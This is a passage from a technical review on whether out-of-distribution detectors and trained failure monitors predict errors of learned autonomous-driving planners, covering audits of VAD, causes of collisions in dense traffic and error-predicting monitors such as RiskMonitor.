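One remedy that takes little effort is to fit the detector only to training inputs that the network classifies correctly. Engineers usually fit it to all the training data, including inputs that the network still gets wrong after training. One network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these often lay far from the rest of their class, which stretched the region that the detector accepted. Removing such images raised the share of errors that one detector caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. The gain is small, but the idea should carry over to planners. A scene in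 which the planner still fails after training shouldn't serve as an example of normal operation.

### Scores that do not measure novelty

The assumption of a perfect detector favors OOD detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that common detectors that use the features or outputs of a network trained only on familiar data don't measure novelty properly either.

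Feature-based detectors measure whether the network represents an input unusually. But a classifier learns only the features that help it tell its own classes apart. Li and colleagues trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The features of cats and dogs overlapped so much that Mahalanobis distance separated familiar images from dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. In a larger test on four networks, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector wouldn't have the unfamiliar data in advance. Even this classifier made errors on the harder datasets, so the features lacked some of the information needed to separate the two groups. Planners may have the same weakness, since imitation training rewards only the features that help to reproduce human trajectories.

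Output-based detectors treat a network's uncertainty as a sign that the input is novel, so they can flag a routine input when the network is unsure and accept a strange one when it is confident. Across 14 networks, their false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR95) averaged more than 60%.

By Bayes' rule, the chance that an input is OOD depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), but density-based detectors estimate only p(x). Li and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves of equal width, one centred on 0 for familiar inputs and one centred on 2 for unfamiliar ones. Suppose x measures how crowded the road is, in standard deviations from the average. A very quiet road at −2 and a very crowded one at 2 are equally rare in the training data, so the detector gives them the same novelty score. But the crowded value is about 7 times as common among unfamiliar scenes as among familiar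 ones, while the quiet value is about 400 times as common among familiar scenes. The detector can't use this difference unless somebody first describes the unfamiliar scenes.

A detector's score may therefore not indicate whether a decision is safe, because the score may not measure how novel the input is, and novelty may not predict failure. Both criticisms come from work on classifiers, so finding out how well novelty predicts failure in driving requires testing a planner.

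### An audit of a planner

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, ran such a test on VAD, an end-to-end planner that turns camera images into a bird's-eye view of the scene and plans six positions over the next 3 seconds. A frame counted as a failure if the planned trajectory was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's, or if it hit another road user where the human driver's did not. VAD failed in 1,606 of the 5,119 nuScenes frames they used, or 31%.

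For the novelty scores, they compressed VAD's features to 128 numbers and fitted a Gaussian mixture to those of the training frames. The other monitors were small neural networks that they trained to predict failures, using different information:

| Information | Type of monitor | AUROC for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Front-camera features | Novelty score | 0.500 |
| Bird's-eye-view features | Novelty score | 0.526 |
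| Ego state and driving command | Trained on failures | 0.753 |
| Planned trajectory and command | Trained on failures | 0.815 |
| VAD's internal planning features | Trained on failures | 0.844 |
| Ego state, command and planned trajectory | Trained on failures | 0.900 |
| All of these, with the planning features | Trained on failures | 0.890 |

The camera-based novelty score predicted failure no better than chance. A monitor using 24 numbers that describe the ego vehicle's motion, its command and its planned path predicted failure well, and adding 512 numbers from inside the planner didn't improve its predictions. If a car rejected the 20% of frames the monitor rated riskiest, the failure rate would fall from 31% to 17% in the remaining frames.

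The comparison puts novelty detection at a slight disadvantage. Advani and colleagues computed novelty only from the camera and bird's-eye-view features, so they didn't test whether unusual planning features would have predicted failure. They also averaged the bird's-eye-view features over the whole scene, which removes most of the information about where things are. The test frames came from the same dataset as the training frames, so probably few were very unfamiliar. The audit is good evidence that ordinary variation in novelty is a poor predictor of VAD's failures, but it can't show how VAD would perform in very unfamiliar scenes.

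Novelty did predict errors in lane mapping. The same researchers tested LaneSegNet, which maps lanes from camera images, on 4,439 frames. Novelty of its bird's-eye-view features predicted large errors in lane position with an AUROC of 0.729, compared with 0.780 for the best monitor trained on internal features and 0.825 for one trained on the predicted lanes. Novelty may work better here because an unusual-looking road is hard to map, whereas a plan's distance from the human's path depends more on speed and manoeuvre. The AUROC of 0.753 for ego state and command alone fits this explanation.

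The trained monitors' high scores also call for some caution, because the tests were open-loop and covered only two networks, and a plan 2 metres from the human's may be perfectly safe. Much of the difference between the plans and the human's driving came from speed. After 3 seconds, 79% of eligible plans were more than a metre ahead of or behind the human's position, while 31% were more than a metre to the side. Some of the monitors' success also came from distinguishing turns from straight driving. When Advani and colleagues defined failure as a heading error of more than 10 degrees, the driving command alone scored 0.795, because such errors are common in turns and rare elsewhere. Within sharp turns, every monitor performed close to chance.

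Failures more directly linked to safety were harder to predict. The monitors scored only about 0.70 at predicting which plans came within a metre of another road user, whether they used the planning features or the 24 outside numbers.

Wiederer and colleagues also found that, in motion prediction, the better novelty detector was worse at identifying errors. They attached two small modules to the same scene encoder, one to estimate density and one trained to predict the forecasting error. The density module detected novelty better, with an AUROC of 0.568 against 0.523, though both are close to the 0.5 expected by chance. To test how well each module ranked errors, they discarded the forecasts it rated most suspicious step by step and averaged the error of those that remained, so lower is better. The trained module scored 0.232 and the density module 0.440, compared with 0.190 for a perfect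 ranking and 0.536 for a random one.

A novelty score can detect planning failures when those failures look unusual. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) describes a monitor for planners trained by reinforcement learning in a simple highway simulator. The monitor uses a network that predicts the last few steps of recent motion. Its score comes from the gradient of the network's loss, which measures how strongly the scene would change the network's last layer if the network were training on it. The monitor detected collisions during merges very accurately, because normal merges and collisions follow clearly different patterns in that simulator. The difference may be harder to detect in dense city traffic, where a bad gap and a good one may differ by half a second.

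### When failure becomes part of the definition

Some of the disagreement is about what "OOD" means. Hodge and colleagues draw the possible inputs as nested regions. The largest, W, is everything that could happen in the world. W contains C, the operational design domain, and C contains M, the part that the model covers. M contains patches labelled B, where the model makes errors because of its structure or the way it learned. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside C. A rare European sign with only a few training images lies inside C but outside M. A sign that the detector failed to learn because of poorly chosen training settings lies in B.

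The caption to this diagram counts B as OOD with respect to the model, but later in the same review Hodge and colleagues describe B as "ID data that cause incorrect inferences", where ID means in-distribution. Under the caption's definition, an ordinary junction that the planner handles badly is OOD, even if the training data contained many such junctions. The claim that OOD detection finds failures then risks being true by definition. It also becomes easy to overstate what OOD detection can do, because a detector that measures distance from the training data can't be expected to find errors on inputs that closely resemble that data.

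There are good reasons to include the model in the definition of OOD. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) treats a definition based only on the data as outlier detection, and holds that whether an input is OOD also depends on the model. Averly and Chao go further and use the model's own predictions to decide which inputs are OOD, as *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) reports. This removes some arbitrary choices. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test images in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Choosing the step at which the images become OOD would be arbitrary if based on the images alone, but anyone can check which ones the network got wrong.

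A drawback of defining OOD relative to a model is that the label applies only to that model. Retraining may change a scene from OOD to familiar even though the road and traffic are the same. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) adds that a model-based approach doesn't help someone who mainly wants to know whether the inputs have changed. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) favor judging the competence of the whole robot rather than one learned part. For instance, a bad forecast for a car that is driving away may not affect the plan.

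When testing a detector, it is safer to label novelty and failure separately, because the results can then show that one does not predict the other, as they did for VAD.

### The case for novelty detection

The main practical advantage of an OOD detector is that engineers can build it without examples of failure. Römer and colleagues point out that deliberately causing failures can endanger a robot and its surroundings, and that there are too many possible failures to label. Examples also become scarcer as planners improve. If a planner fails once in 100,000 scenes, engineers need about 10 million scenes to collect 100 failures, and those may not include the type that occurs next.

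A monitor trained on failures is also a learned system, so it may fail on the same novel inputs as the planner. Li and colleagues demonstrate the risk with a network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with an "other" class containing cups and skyscrapers. It correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" class but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than they do cups. They name autonomous driving as a field where unfamiliar inputs are different each time.

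How serious this is on the road depends on how far conditions shift from the training data. Wiederer and colleagues tested unfamiliar cities and weather, where the module trained to predict errors still ranked them much better than density did (0.272 against 0.462, where lower is better). But the shift was mild, raising the average forecasting error by only a fifth, so the result is weak evidence about a scene unlike anything in the training data, such as a flooded road.

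An OOD detector can help engineers decide where their test results apply. If the planner failed in 1% of familiar test scenes, engineers can use that figure to estimate its average failure rate in familiar scenes on the road. They can't use it for kinds of scenes that the tests never included, where the true rate might be 1% or 50%. Flagging such a scene is useful even if the planner would have driven it well, because nobody has measured the risk. Accepting a scene means only that the measured failure rate is relevant, and in dense traffic that rate may be high.

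## How learned planners fail in dense, familiar traffic

Recordings of city driving contain many busy junctions, so an OOD detector will usually classify one as familiar. Learned planners still collide there in simulation. The possible causes range from simple geometry to flawed behavior learned from the training data, and some are much better supported by evidence than others.

### Failure rates by scenario type

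Many groups test planners on Val14, a part of nuPlan that *Mosaic* (2026) describes as having 1,118 scenarios of 14 types. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) reports that, with reactive traffic, the widely tested learned planner Diffusion Planner collided in 68 Val14 scenarios. That is 6% of 1,118, although *PC-Diffuser* puts the share at roughly 7%. At 15 seconds per scenario, the planner collided about once every four minutes.

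The simulator may have caused some of these collisions. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata et al., 2024) examined 51 Val14 scenarios in which a rule-based planner scored below 60%. It traced 28 of the low scores to faults such as a starting position too close to an obstacle or a simulated car running a red light.

The failure rate also depends heavily on what the car ahead does. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) describes traffic scenarios altered so that another vehicle creates a danger the ego vehicle can still avoid. In the set where that vehicle brakes, Diffusion Planner failed in 15% of scenarios, up from 2% before the change. Flow Planner, another learned planner, failed in 58%, up from 9%. All the failures were collisions in which the ego vehicle was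 at fault. Braking is among the most common events in any driving dataset, though braking at the worst moment is rarer.

*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) also reports that one planner performed worst in dense, slow traffic behind a braking vehicle. However, a large language model made that diagnosis, so it is weaker evidence than a count of collisions.

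Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards*, give a finer breakdown for eight planners in CARLA. They report driving scores instead of collision rates. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. Three of the stronger learned planners scored as follows:

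| Scenario | TF++ | PlanT 2.0 | CaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn at traffic lights | 92.9 | 87.9 | 18.0 |
| Left turn without lights | 89.1 | 81.5 | 88.6 |
| Leaving a parking space | 84.7 | 100.0 | 51.9 |
| Passing a parked vehicle on a two-way road | 62.6 | 97.9 | 41.2 |
| Passing roadworks on a two-way road | 27.2 | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| Object crossing the road | 60.3 | 43.9 | 62.7 |
| Turning where a pedestrian may cross | 22.3 | 8.6 | 27.0 |

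The planners TF++, PlanT 2.0 and CaRL all did badly at turns with pedestrians, which are ordinary in city driving. TF++ drives from a camera and a laser scanner, but PlanT 2.0 and CaRL receive the exact state of the traffic from the simulator, so knowing exactly where everyone is doesn't prevent low scores.

### Small margins

The simplest cause is that dense traffic leaves less room for error, so a planner can fail more often there even if it is just as accurate and the street is just as familiar. Suppose that the car's sideways position differs from the ideal by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. With 3 metres of clearance, the car would touch something only if the error reached ten standard deviations, which practically never happens. With 0.6 metres of clearance on one side, an error of two standard deviations in that direction is enough, and the error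 exceeds that 2.3% of the time. If the car has 0.6 metres on each side, between parked cars and oncoming traffic, the risk doubles to 4.6%.

Near misses seem to be common. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested four end-to-end planners on nuScenes and found that between 7.4% and 8.1% of plans came within a metre of another road user, with UniAD at 8.1%. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* reports a collision rate of 0.53% for UniAD's planner on the same dataset. The two measures differ in more than distance, so the comparison is rough, but many plans evidently leave little room for error. A textbook planner that searches a grid of possible paths collided in 0.14% of cases, which suggests that most of UniAD's collisions were avoidable.

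None of these tests varied clearance alone. The arithmetic makes small margins a very plausible cause of failure, but it is unknown what share of real failures they cause.

### Many encounters

A busy street also gives the planner more chances to fail. If a junction involves 20 independent conflicts with other road users and the planner has a 0.1% chance of mishandling each, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. Real conflicts are not independent, since one braking car affects everybody behind it, so failures tend to cluster and the chance of at least one is usually somewhat lower than this.

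Atasever and colleagues' results fit this account. They tested the planners in dense traffic in one simulated town, on short routes with 3 intersections and long routes with 10. TF++ scored 90.2 on the short routes and 55.3 on the long ones, and PlanT 2.0's score fell from 84.1 to 56.1. CaRL's score fell less, from 83.8 to 73.5, and its infraction penalty didn't change. Longer routes also give errors more time to build up, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

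There is little evidence that denser traffic on the same route is harder for learned planners. Hallgarten and colleagues tested lane changes in low, medium and high traffic density, with ten scenarios for each. The five learned planners averaged 17, 26 and 25 out of 100 respectively, so scores did not fall as density increased. Most of these planners often failed to reach the target lane at any density, which may have hidden an effect of traffic.

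*ScenePilot* (2026) describes a test that added up to 50 background vehicles to a left turn in which another car was already trying to cause a crash. The average collision rate rose only from 0.89 to 0.91, but it had little room to rise.

### Traffic that reacts

Other drivers respond to the ego vehicle, so what they do next depends on its plan. Suppose two cars meet where the road narrows, and in the recordings each goes first half the time. A model that predicts each car separately gives each a 50% chance of going first. Multiplying these gives a 25% chance that both go at once, although this almost never happened in the recordings. A planner that uses such forecasts may predict a conflict where there is none, or rely on a gap that its own movement will close.

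Predicting all the cars jointly removes the impossible combinations, but *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (Yadav and Meisen, 2026) argues that joint models assume idealised cooperation, so the ego vehicle's plan becomes unreliable when another driver doesn't cooperate as expected. The paper's model predicts the ego vehicle separately and the surrounding cars jointly, but the paper does not measure how much this choice helps.

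On nuScenes, with a new plan every second, the model collided in 2.24% of 6-second runs after training with replayed traffic, 2.10% after training with traffic that reacts, and 2.00% after training with a mixture of the two. These differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Reactive training reduced collisions by more than 23% in the first second of driving, but training with replayed traffic worked better in the last two seconds.

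All the test traffic was replayed, so the other cars could not respond to the ego vehicle. *nuPlan-R*, which uses learned road users, shows that the choice of traffic model affects the results. Poor modelling of mutual reactions may plausibly cause a large share of collisions, but this is not well established.

### Several good choices

If half the recorded drivers at a junction go and half wait, a planner with a single output can end up doing neither, because training it to minimise the squared distance from the human driver's position leads it to predict the average position. If the drivers who go are 20 metres ahead after a few seconds and those who wait have not moved, the average is 10 metres ahead, which may be in the middle of the junction.

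Most current planners produce several candidate plans, partly to avoid averaging incompatible choices. It is hard to tell from collision statistics how often they still do this, so the averaging effect is well established mathematically, but its role in current crashes is less certain.

A planner that chooses among separate candidates can also fail by always picking the most probable one. If it gives "wait" a probability of 0.55 and "go" 0.45, it waits. A tenth of a second later the scene looks almost the same, so it waits again. It may never go, although humans in that position go nearly half the time.

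Simulation studies have documented many cases of vehicles getting stuck. CaRL completed only 18% of the route in left turns at traffic lights, but committed no infractions. In Atasever and colleagues' comparison, four of the eight planners stopped after 14.6% of the route, also without an infraction, when an oncoming driver ran a red light. The identical figures from four different designs suggest that something in that scenario blocks the road, so a stalled car does not always mean the planner was overcautious.

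Reducing this caution can lead to more collisions. In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added an optimisation step that adjusts VAD's trajectories and includes a term rewarding progress along the route. On 36 test routes, removing that term cut collisions from 10 to 2, but the share of the route completed fell from 75% to 58%. Even per kilometre driven, collisions fell from 3.18 to 0.79. Hu and colleagues warn that a planner can have a low collision count simply because the car stalled before reaching the place where the scenario's conflict occurs.

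### Compounding error

Once a planner's small errors have moved the car into a position that doesn't appear in its training recordings, the planner is more likely to make another error, which moves the car even further from the recorded positions.

Ross and Bagnell gave this a mathematical form in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Let T be the number of decisions in a drive, and ε the average chance that the learner departs from the expert's choice in situations the expert visits. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

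J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the total expected cost. One factor of T is there because the first mistake can occur at any of the T steps. The other is there because, in the worst case, the learner never recovers and pays the full cost at every remaining step.

A 15-second nuPlan test with ten decisions a second has T = 150. If ε is 0.0001, the bound allows 150² × 0.0001 = 2.25 units of extra cost, while independent mistakes that each affect only one step would add only Tε = 0.015. Halving the length of the drive cuts the bound to a quarter. A planner that can steer back to a normal position does much better than this worst case, but recovery is harder in dense traffic because there is less room.

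Yadav and Meisen measured the effect at an intersection in Frankfurt that a drone had filmed from above. Their model produced a 6-second trajectory, and they varied how often it replanned. A model that never replans drives the whole trajectory from a real recorded situation, while one that replans every half second soon has to work from situations it created itself. The table gives the share of runs with a collision:

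| Time between plans | Trained on recordings only | Also trained on its own driving |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s (no replanning) | 1.43% | 1.31% |
| 2 s | 3.19% | 1.33% |
| 1 s | 10.13% | 2.08% |
| 0.5 s | 14.04% | 5.81% |

Because the recorded traffic was the same in every row, the tenfold rise in the middle column comes from replanning. The much smaller numbers on the right indicate that most of the rise was due to the model's lack of practice with its own errors.

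On nuScenes, which contains less crowded scenes, the collision rate of the model trained on recordings rose only from 2.98% without replanning to 3.95% with replanning every half second. Without replanning, the model collided less often at the dense intersection than on nuScenes. The datasets differ in other ways, but density seems to have increased collisions mainly by making the model's own errors more dangerous.

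Compounding error is the cause with the clearest experimental support. But the exact rates are not reliable estimates for real roads, because the replayed cars couldn't brake for the ego vehicle and the model had no navigation route to follow.

On nuScenes, training the model on its own driving reduced collisions by 27% when it replanned every second. Measuring distance from the human's path would have missed this improvement, because the two versions of the model stayed equally close to the recorded trajectory at every replanning rate. Small corrections at the right moment were enough to reduce collisions, which fits the earlier point about margins.

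Because errors compound, a planner's own actions can also turn a familiar scene into an unfamiliar one. A car that hesitates before a left turn may still be in the middle of the junction when the oncoming traffic arrives, a situation few recorded drivers were ever in. An OOD detector could correctly flag that moment and still be too late, because the planner hesitated while the scene was familiar.

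### Shortcuts

A planner can also score well in training by relying on the wrong information. If a car waits 30 seconds at a red light and is recorded ten times a second, the right action is to stay put in 299 of the 300 frames. A planner that learns "if stationary, remain stationary" is right 99.7% of the time without using the light, but it never drives off. Researchers use the term causal confusion for this mistake of treating something that accompanies the human's action as its cause.

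The best evidence here is the earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues, whose network drove much better in closed loop when it was not given the ego vehicle's past motion as input. Although past motion predicts very well what a human driver will do next, it is a poor guide to what the planner should do after making a mistake. Hu and colleagues cite *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024), which similarly found that the ego vehicle's state can largely explain open-loop distance scores.

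One of Hu and colleagues' examples looks like the red-light problem. On one route, VAD produced a zero-length plan with the brake fully on, and the car stayed at its starting point until time ran out. They didn't investigate why. VAD may have learned to associate being stopped with staying stopped, though there are other possible explanations. Shortcuts have been shown to cause poor closed-loop driving, but it's less clear how many collisions in dense traffic they cause.

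### New combinations and hidden road users

A scene can be new even when each of its elements is common. Twenty common elements, such as a parked van, a cyclist and a turning bus, can form 1,140 different groups of three, and no dataset will have many examples of every one. A detector that measures only how common each element is would accept all these groups.

Hallgarten and colleagues built scenes of this kind by adding parked cars, traffic cones, pedestrians and new destinations to nuPlan recordings. Five learned planners scored between 50 and 75 on Val14 but only between 4 and 25 on the new scenes. Some of these scenes, such as accident sites with overlapping vehicles, are plainly unfamiliar, so the drop isn't all due to new combinations of common elements.

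New combinations are a plausible cause of failure, but the evidence is indirect. In the CARLA results above, PlanT 2.0 scored 97.9 at passing a parked vehicle on a two-way road and 8.9 at passing roadworks on the same type of road. A rule-based planner, which has no training data to generalise from, also fell from 66.7 to 18.1, so the roadworks scenario may simply be harder.

In dense traffic, a bus can also hide a pedestrian, and a planner that works from an object list gets no sign that anyone is there. Xiong and colleagues counted a plan as risky if it came within a metre of another road user, and they traced the risky plans of their four planners to the object concerned. The planner had failed to detect the object in 11% to 21% of cases and had detected it but planned too close anyway in 71% to 85%. The remaining objects belonged to classes that the benchmark doesn't score. In one simulated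 run, UniAD detected a road user approaching from the side and still planned to go straight ahead.

Occlusion is only one cause of missed detections, so it can explain at most about a fifth of the risky plans in this test. The share may be higher on the road, because people labelled the objects from the recording car's own sensors and may have missed those that were completely hidden. Still, better detection alone would leave most of these plans unchanged, because the failure usually came later, in forecasting the other road user's movement or choosing the trajectory.

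### Training on the planner's own mistakes

If planners fail in situations they create themselves, an obvious remedy is to train them in those situations. The difficulty is finding a training signal, because human drivers never demonstrated what to do in them.

Yadav and Meisen let the model drive for 2 seconds, then trained it to return to the path that the human took. At the Frankfurt intersection, this cut collisions by 59% when the model replanned every half second and by 79% when it replanned every second. Each training run has to correct the candidate trajectory that the model followed. When they instead corrected whichever candidate was nearest to the human's path at each stage, the best candidate at half-second replanning was on average 2.35 metres from the human's path instead of 1.39, and collisions rose from 3.08% to 3.50%.

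*Validity Learning on Failures* describes a method that doesn't need the human's path. The researchers run a trained planner through 12-second pieces of recorded CARLA traffic and save the situations from every run in which it fails. A program then checks each candidate trajectory in those situations for collisions, traffic violations, discomfort and lack of progress. The loss is

−log Σ P(τ), summed over all valid candidates τ

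In the left-turn example, suppose the planner assigns probabilities of 0.55 to "go now", 0.40 to "wait" and 0.05 to "creep forward", and going now would cause a crash. The other two candidates are valid and have a combined probability of 0.45, so the loss is 0.80. Training can reduce the loss by moving probability from "go now" to either valid candidate, whereas ordinary imitation would reward only the candidate closest to what a human did.

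The researchers tested the result on 220 short scenarios with reactive traffic, and in replayed traffic:

| Training | Success, reactive traffic | Runs with a collision, replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 48.7% | 29.1% |
| Imitation, then the new loss on expert data | 49.2% | 28.1% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 60.4% | 22.1% |
| Imitation, then the new loss on failures | 72.3% | 15.7% |

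The second row shows that the new loss hardly helped on ordinary expert driving, so the gain came from the failures. Reinforcement learning gained about half as much despite more training steps, probably because it learns from one action at a time, while the new loss compares all the candidates at once.

The average distance between collisions in replayed traffic doubled from 172 to 345 metres. Collisions were still frequent, though the scenarios are deliberately difficult. The method also scores a trajectory using the recorded movements of other road users, so the planner can't learn from it how they would have reacted to a different move.

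CaRL, which was trained entirely with reinforcement learning, had the fewest penalties of the eight planners on Atasever and colleagues' long routes, but it was also the planner that got stuck at traffic lights. The planners differed in their inputs and controllers too, so the training method may not be the cause of either result.

Hu and colleagues corrected the output of the VAD planner without changing the planner itself. Over 220 routes, their optimisation step, together with a radar-based speed limit and gentler braking, reduced collisions from 117 to 97. The car also covered more distance, so collisions per kilometre fell from 8.19 to 5.62. VAD and the correction together took about 230 milliseconds per step, far too slow for a planner that has to run 20 times a second.

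## Predicting the planner's own errors

Learned planners often fail in scenes that resemble their training data, so some runtime checks examine the planner's decision rather than whether the scene is new. These checks, called failure monitors, estimate decision uncertainty, which is how likely the chosen trajectory is to be wrong or to break a safety rule. The estimate can come from disagreement between several models, a network trained on past mistakes, unexpected and harmful events in traffic, or a mismatch between the plan and the planner's written explanation of it. How well each method works in dense traffic depends partly on the source of the uncertainty.

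### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that more training data would remove. A planner trained on three roundabouts has a lot of it at a fourth. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the situation. If half of all drivers yield at a narrow gap, a million more recordings will teach the planner that the chance of yielding is 50%, but not whether the next driver will yield.

Engineers can estimate both by training several models on the same data. Suppose five models each give a probability p that an oncoming driver will yield. Counting "yields" as 1 and "doesn't yield" as 0, the variance of the outcome splits into two parts:

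total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p across the models

The first part is inherent, and the second would shrink with more data. Two junctions with invented numbers show the difference:

| | The five values of p | Inherent | Removable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-recorded junction | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Rarely recorded junction | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.122 | 0.128 | 0.25 |

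The average forecast is 50% at both, but more recordings would help only at the second.

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, suggest that much of the uncertainty in traffic forecasting is inherent because human behaviour is partly random. Dense traffic increases this uncertainty, since ten road users with two plausible moves each can produce 1,024 combinations, and some road users may be hidden behind a bus. How much of the uncertainty is inherent also depends on the planner's inputs. If the object list leaves out indicator lights, the planner can't learn from any amount of data whether a particular car is about to turn, but adding the lights would remove some of the uncertainty.

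### Disagreement among an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of models that engineers train separately for the same task. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, built a planner around one and called the method robust imitative planning. Each model k takes in the scene x and gives every possible trajectory y a likelihood q_k(y | x) of coming from an expert driver. The training signal is ordinary imitation: each model learns to give high likelihood to the trajectories that humans drove. The uncertainty of a plan is the variance of its log-likelihood across the models:

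u(y) = Var_k [log q_k(y | x)]

Suppose three models give "go now" log-likelihoods of −1, −1 and −7, and all three give "wait" −4. The variance is 8 for going and 0 for waiting. Filos and colleagues also use the ensemble to choose the plan. One version picks the plan with the highest average log-likelihood, here going (−3 against −4). A more cautious version picks the plan with the highest minimum log-likelihood, here waiting (−4 against −7).

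On nuScenes recordings from Boston, the trajectories of an earlier single-model method averaged 3.64 metres from the human driver's path. The averaging version reduced this to 3.39 metres and the worst-case version to 3.29. An ensemble that used its most optimistic model reached 3.53, so roughly a third of the worst-case version's improvement didn't require caution. The test was open-loop, so it doesn't show whether caution prevented collisions.

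An ensemble's main weakness in familiar, dense traffic is that its disagreement reflects only the removable uncertainty. At the well-recorded junction above, the five models agree perfectly, although the oncoming driver is equally likely to make either choice. Models trained on the same recordings may also share the same mistakes. Filos and colleagues propose using the variance to detect unfamiliar scenes, and it is closer to an OOD detector than to a general failure monitor.

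Xiong and colleagues tested ensembles on the end-to-end planners UniAD and VAD, using five retrained copies of each. They got the best score by applying a hand-written collision rule to each copy's forecasts and combining the results by vote. This method predicted which plans would come within a metre of another road user, with an AUROC of 0.815 on UniAD and 0.700 on VAD. On UniAD, they also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which needs less computation and switches off random parts of one network to obtain varying plans. The spread of those plans' endpoints scored 0.640 on recordings and 0.504 in simulation, which is no better than guessing. They didn't test the variance of log-likelihoods that Filos and colleagues use, so these results are only indirect evidence against robust imitative planning.

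### Training a network to predict the error

A monitor can instead learn from the planner's past mistakes. Engineers run the trained planner on recordings, compute how wrong each output was, and train a small network, often called a head, to predict that error from the planner's internal features. They keep the planner's weights fixed, so adding the head doesn't change how the planner drives.

Shao, Li and Wang (2023), in *Self-Aware Trajectory Prediction for Safe Autonomous Driving*, built such a head for a motion predictor. Its inputs are features from the predictor's middle layer, which describe how road users interact, together with the predicted trajectory. For each half-second step over 3 seconds, it learns to predict

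z_t = ‖s_t − ŝ_t‖

where s_t is a road user's actual position and ŝ_t the forecast. The error module that Wiederer and colleagues attached to their scene encoder in 2023 has a similar training signal. Because these heads learn from errors that actually occurred, they can respond to both kinds of uncertainty.

The same target works badly for the ego vehicle's plan. If half the recorded drivers waited at a junction and half drove on, ending up 20 metres ahead, a plan to wait has an expected error of 10 metres even though waiting is safe. A plan that differs from the human's path by only half a metre may hit a parked car.

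RiskMonitor, which Xiong and colleagues called CATPlan in an earlier version, predicts danger directly. Planners such as UniAD and VAD represent their own plan and each road user as vectors called tokens. RiskMonitor compares the plan's token with those of the road users through attention, a mechanism that gives more weight to the more relevant ones. The stronger version also receives the planner's forecast of where each road user will be relative to the ego vehicle at every future step. It scores each road user a separately and computes

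risk = σ(s + max_a r_a)

where s is the score for the scene as a whole, r_a the score for road user a, and σ a function that converts any number into a probability. Only the largest r_a counts, because one collision is enough.

The training label comes from the collision term in the planner's own loss, which is positive if the plan passes within 1 metre of a road user's recorded position. The label ignores how large the loss is, since the amount of overlap says little about how severe a crash would be. Xiong and colleagues trained the monitor on 700 nuScenes scenes and tested it on 150 others. The table gives the AUROC for predicting these near misses:

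| Planner | Collision rule applied to the planner's forecasts | RiskMonitor, tokens only | RiskMonitor, tokens and positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.786 | 0.824 | 0.903 |
| VAD | 0.716 | 0.851 | 0.907 |
| GenAD | 0.769 | 0.873 | 0.903 |
| SparseDrive | 0.778 | 0.876 | 0.908 |

The collision rule raises an alarm when the plan overlaps the forecast position of another road user. Most of its alarms are correct, but they cover only 45% to 61% of the near misses. In the rest, the planner has forecast the other road user wrongly, so a monitor that relies only on the planner's forecasts misses them.

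RiskMonitor's 0.907 on VAD is well above the roughly 0.70 for near misses in the audit by Advani and colleagues. In that audit, ego state and planned trajectory were enough to predict many other failures. The two studies used different frames and training setups, but the gap suggests that a monitor needs information about each road user to predict a near miss. REDOUBT, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, has a head with a similar purpose for planners that take an object list as input.

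An AUROC of 0.9 still leaves many false alarms. Xiong and colleagues counted each run of consecutive alarms as one event. At one false alarm every two minutes, the stronger monitor detected 34% to 54% of the dangerous episodes, depending on the planner. At one every 30 seconds, it detected 71% to 84%. Passengers would not accept false alarms this often if every alarm meant hard braking. The test data contained only 50 minutes of driving, too little to measure performance at one false alarm an hour.

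The monitor did prevent collisions in simulation. NeuroNCAP is a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs nuScenes scenes, renders new camera images as the car moves, and puts another road user on a collision course. Xiong and colleagues had the car brake to a standstill at the first alarm. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision:

| Scenario | UniAD alone | With collision rule | With RiskMonitor, tokens only | With RiskMonitor, tokens and positions |
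|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 36.6% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Head-on approach | 85.2% | 81.6% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| Approach from the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 33.3% | 26.5% | 23.7% |

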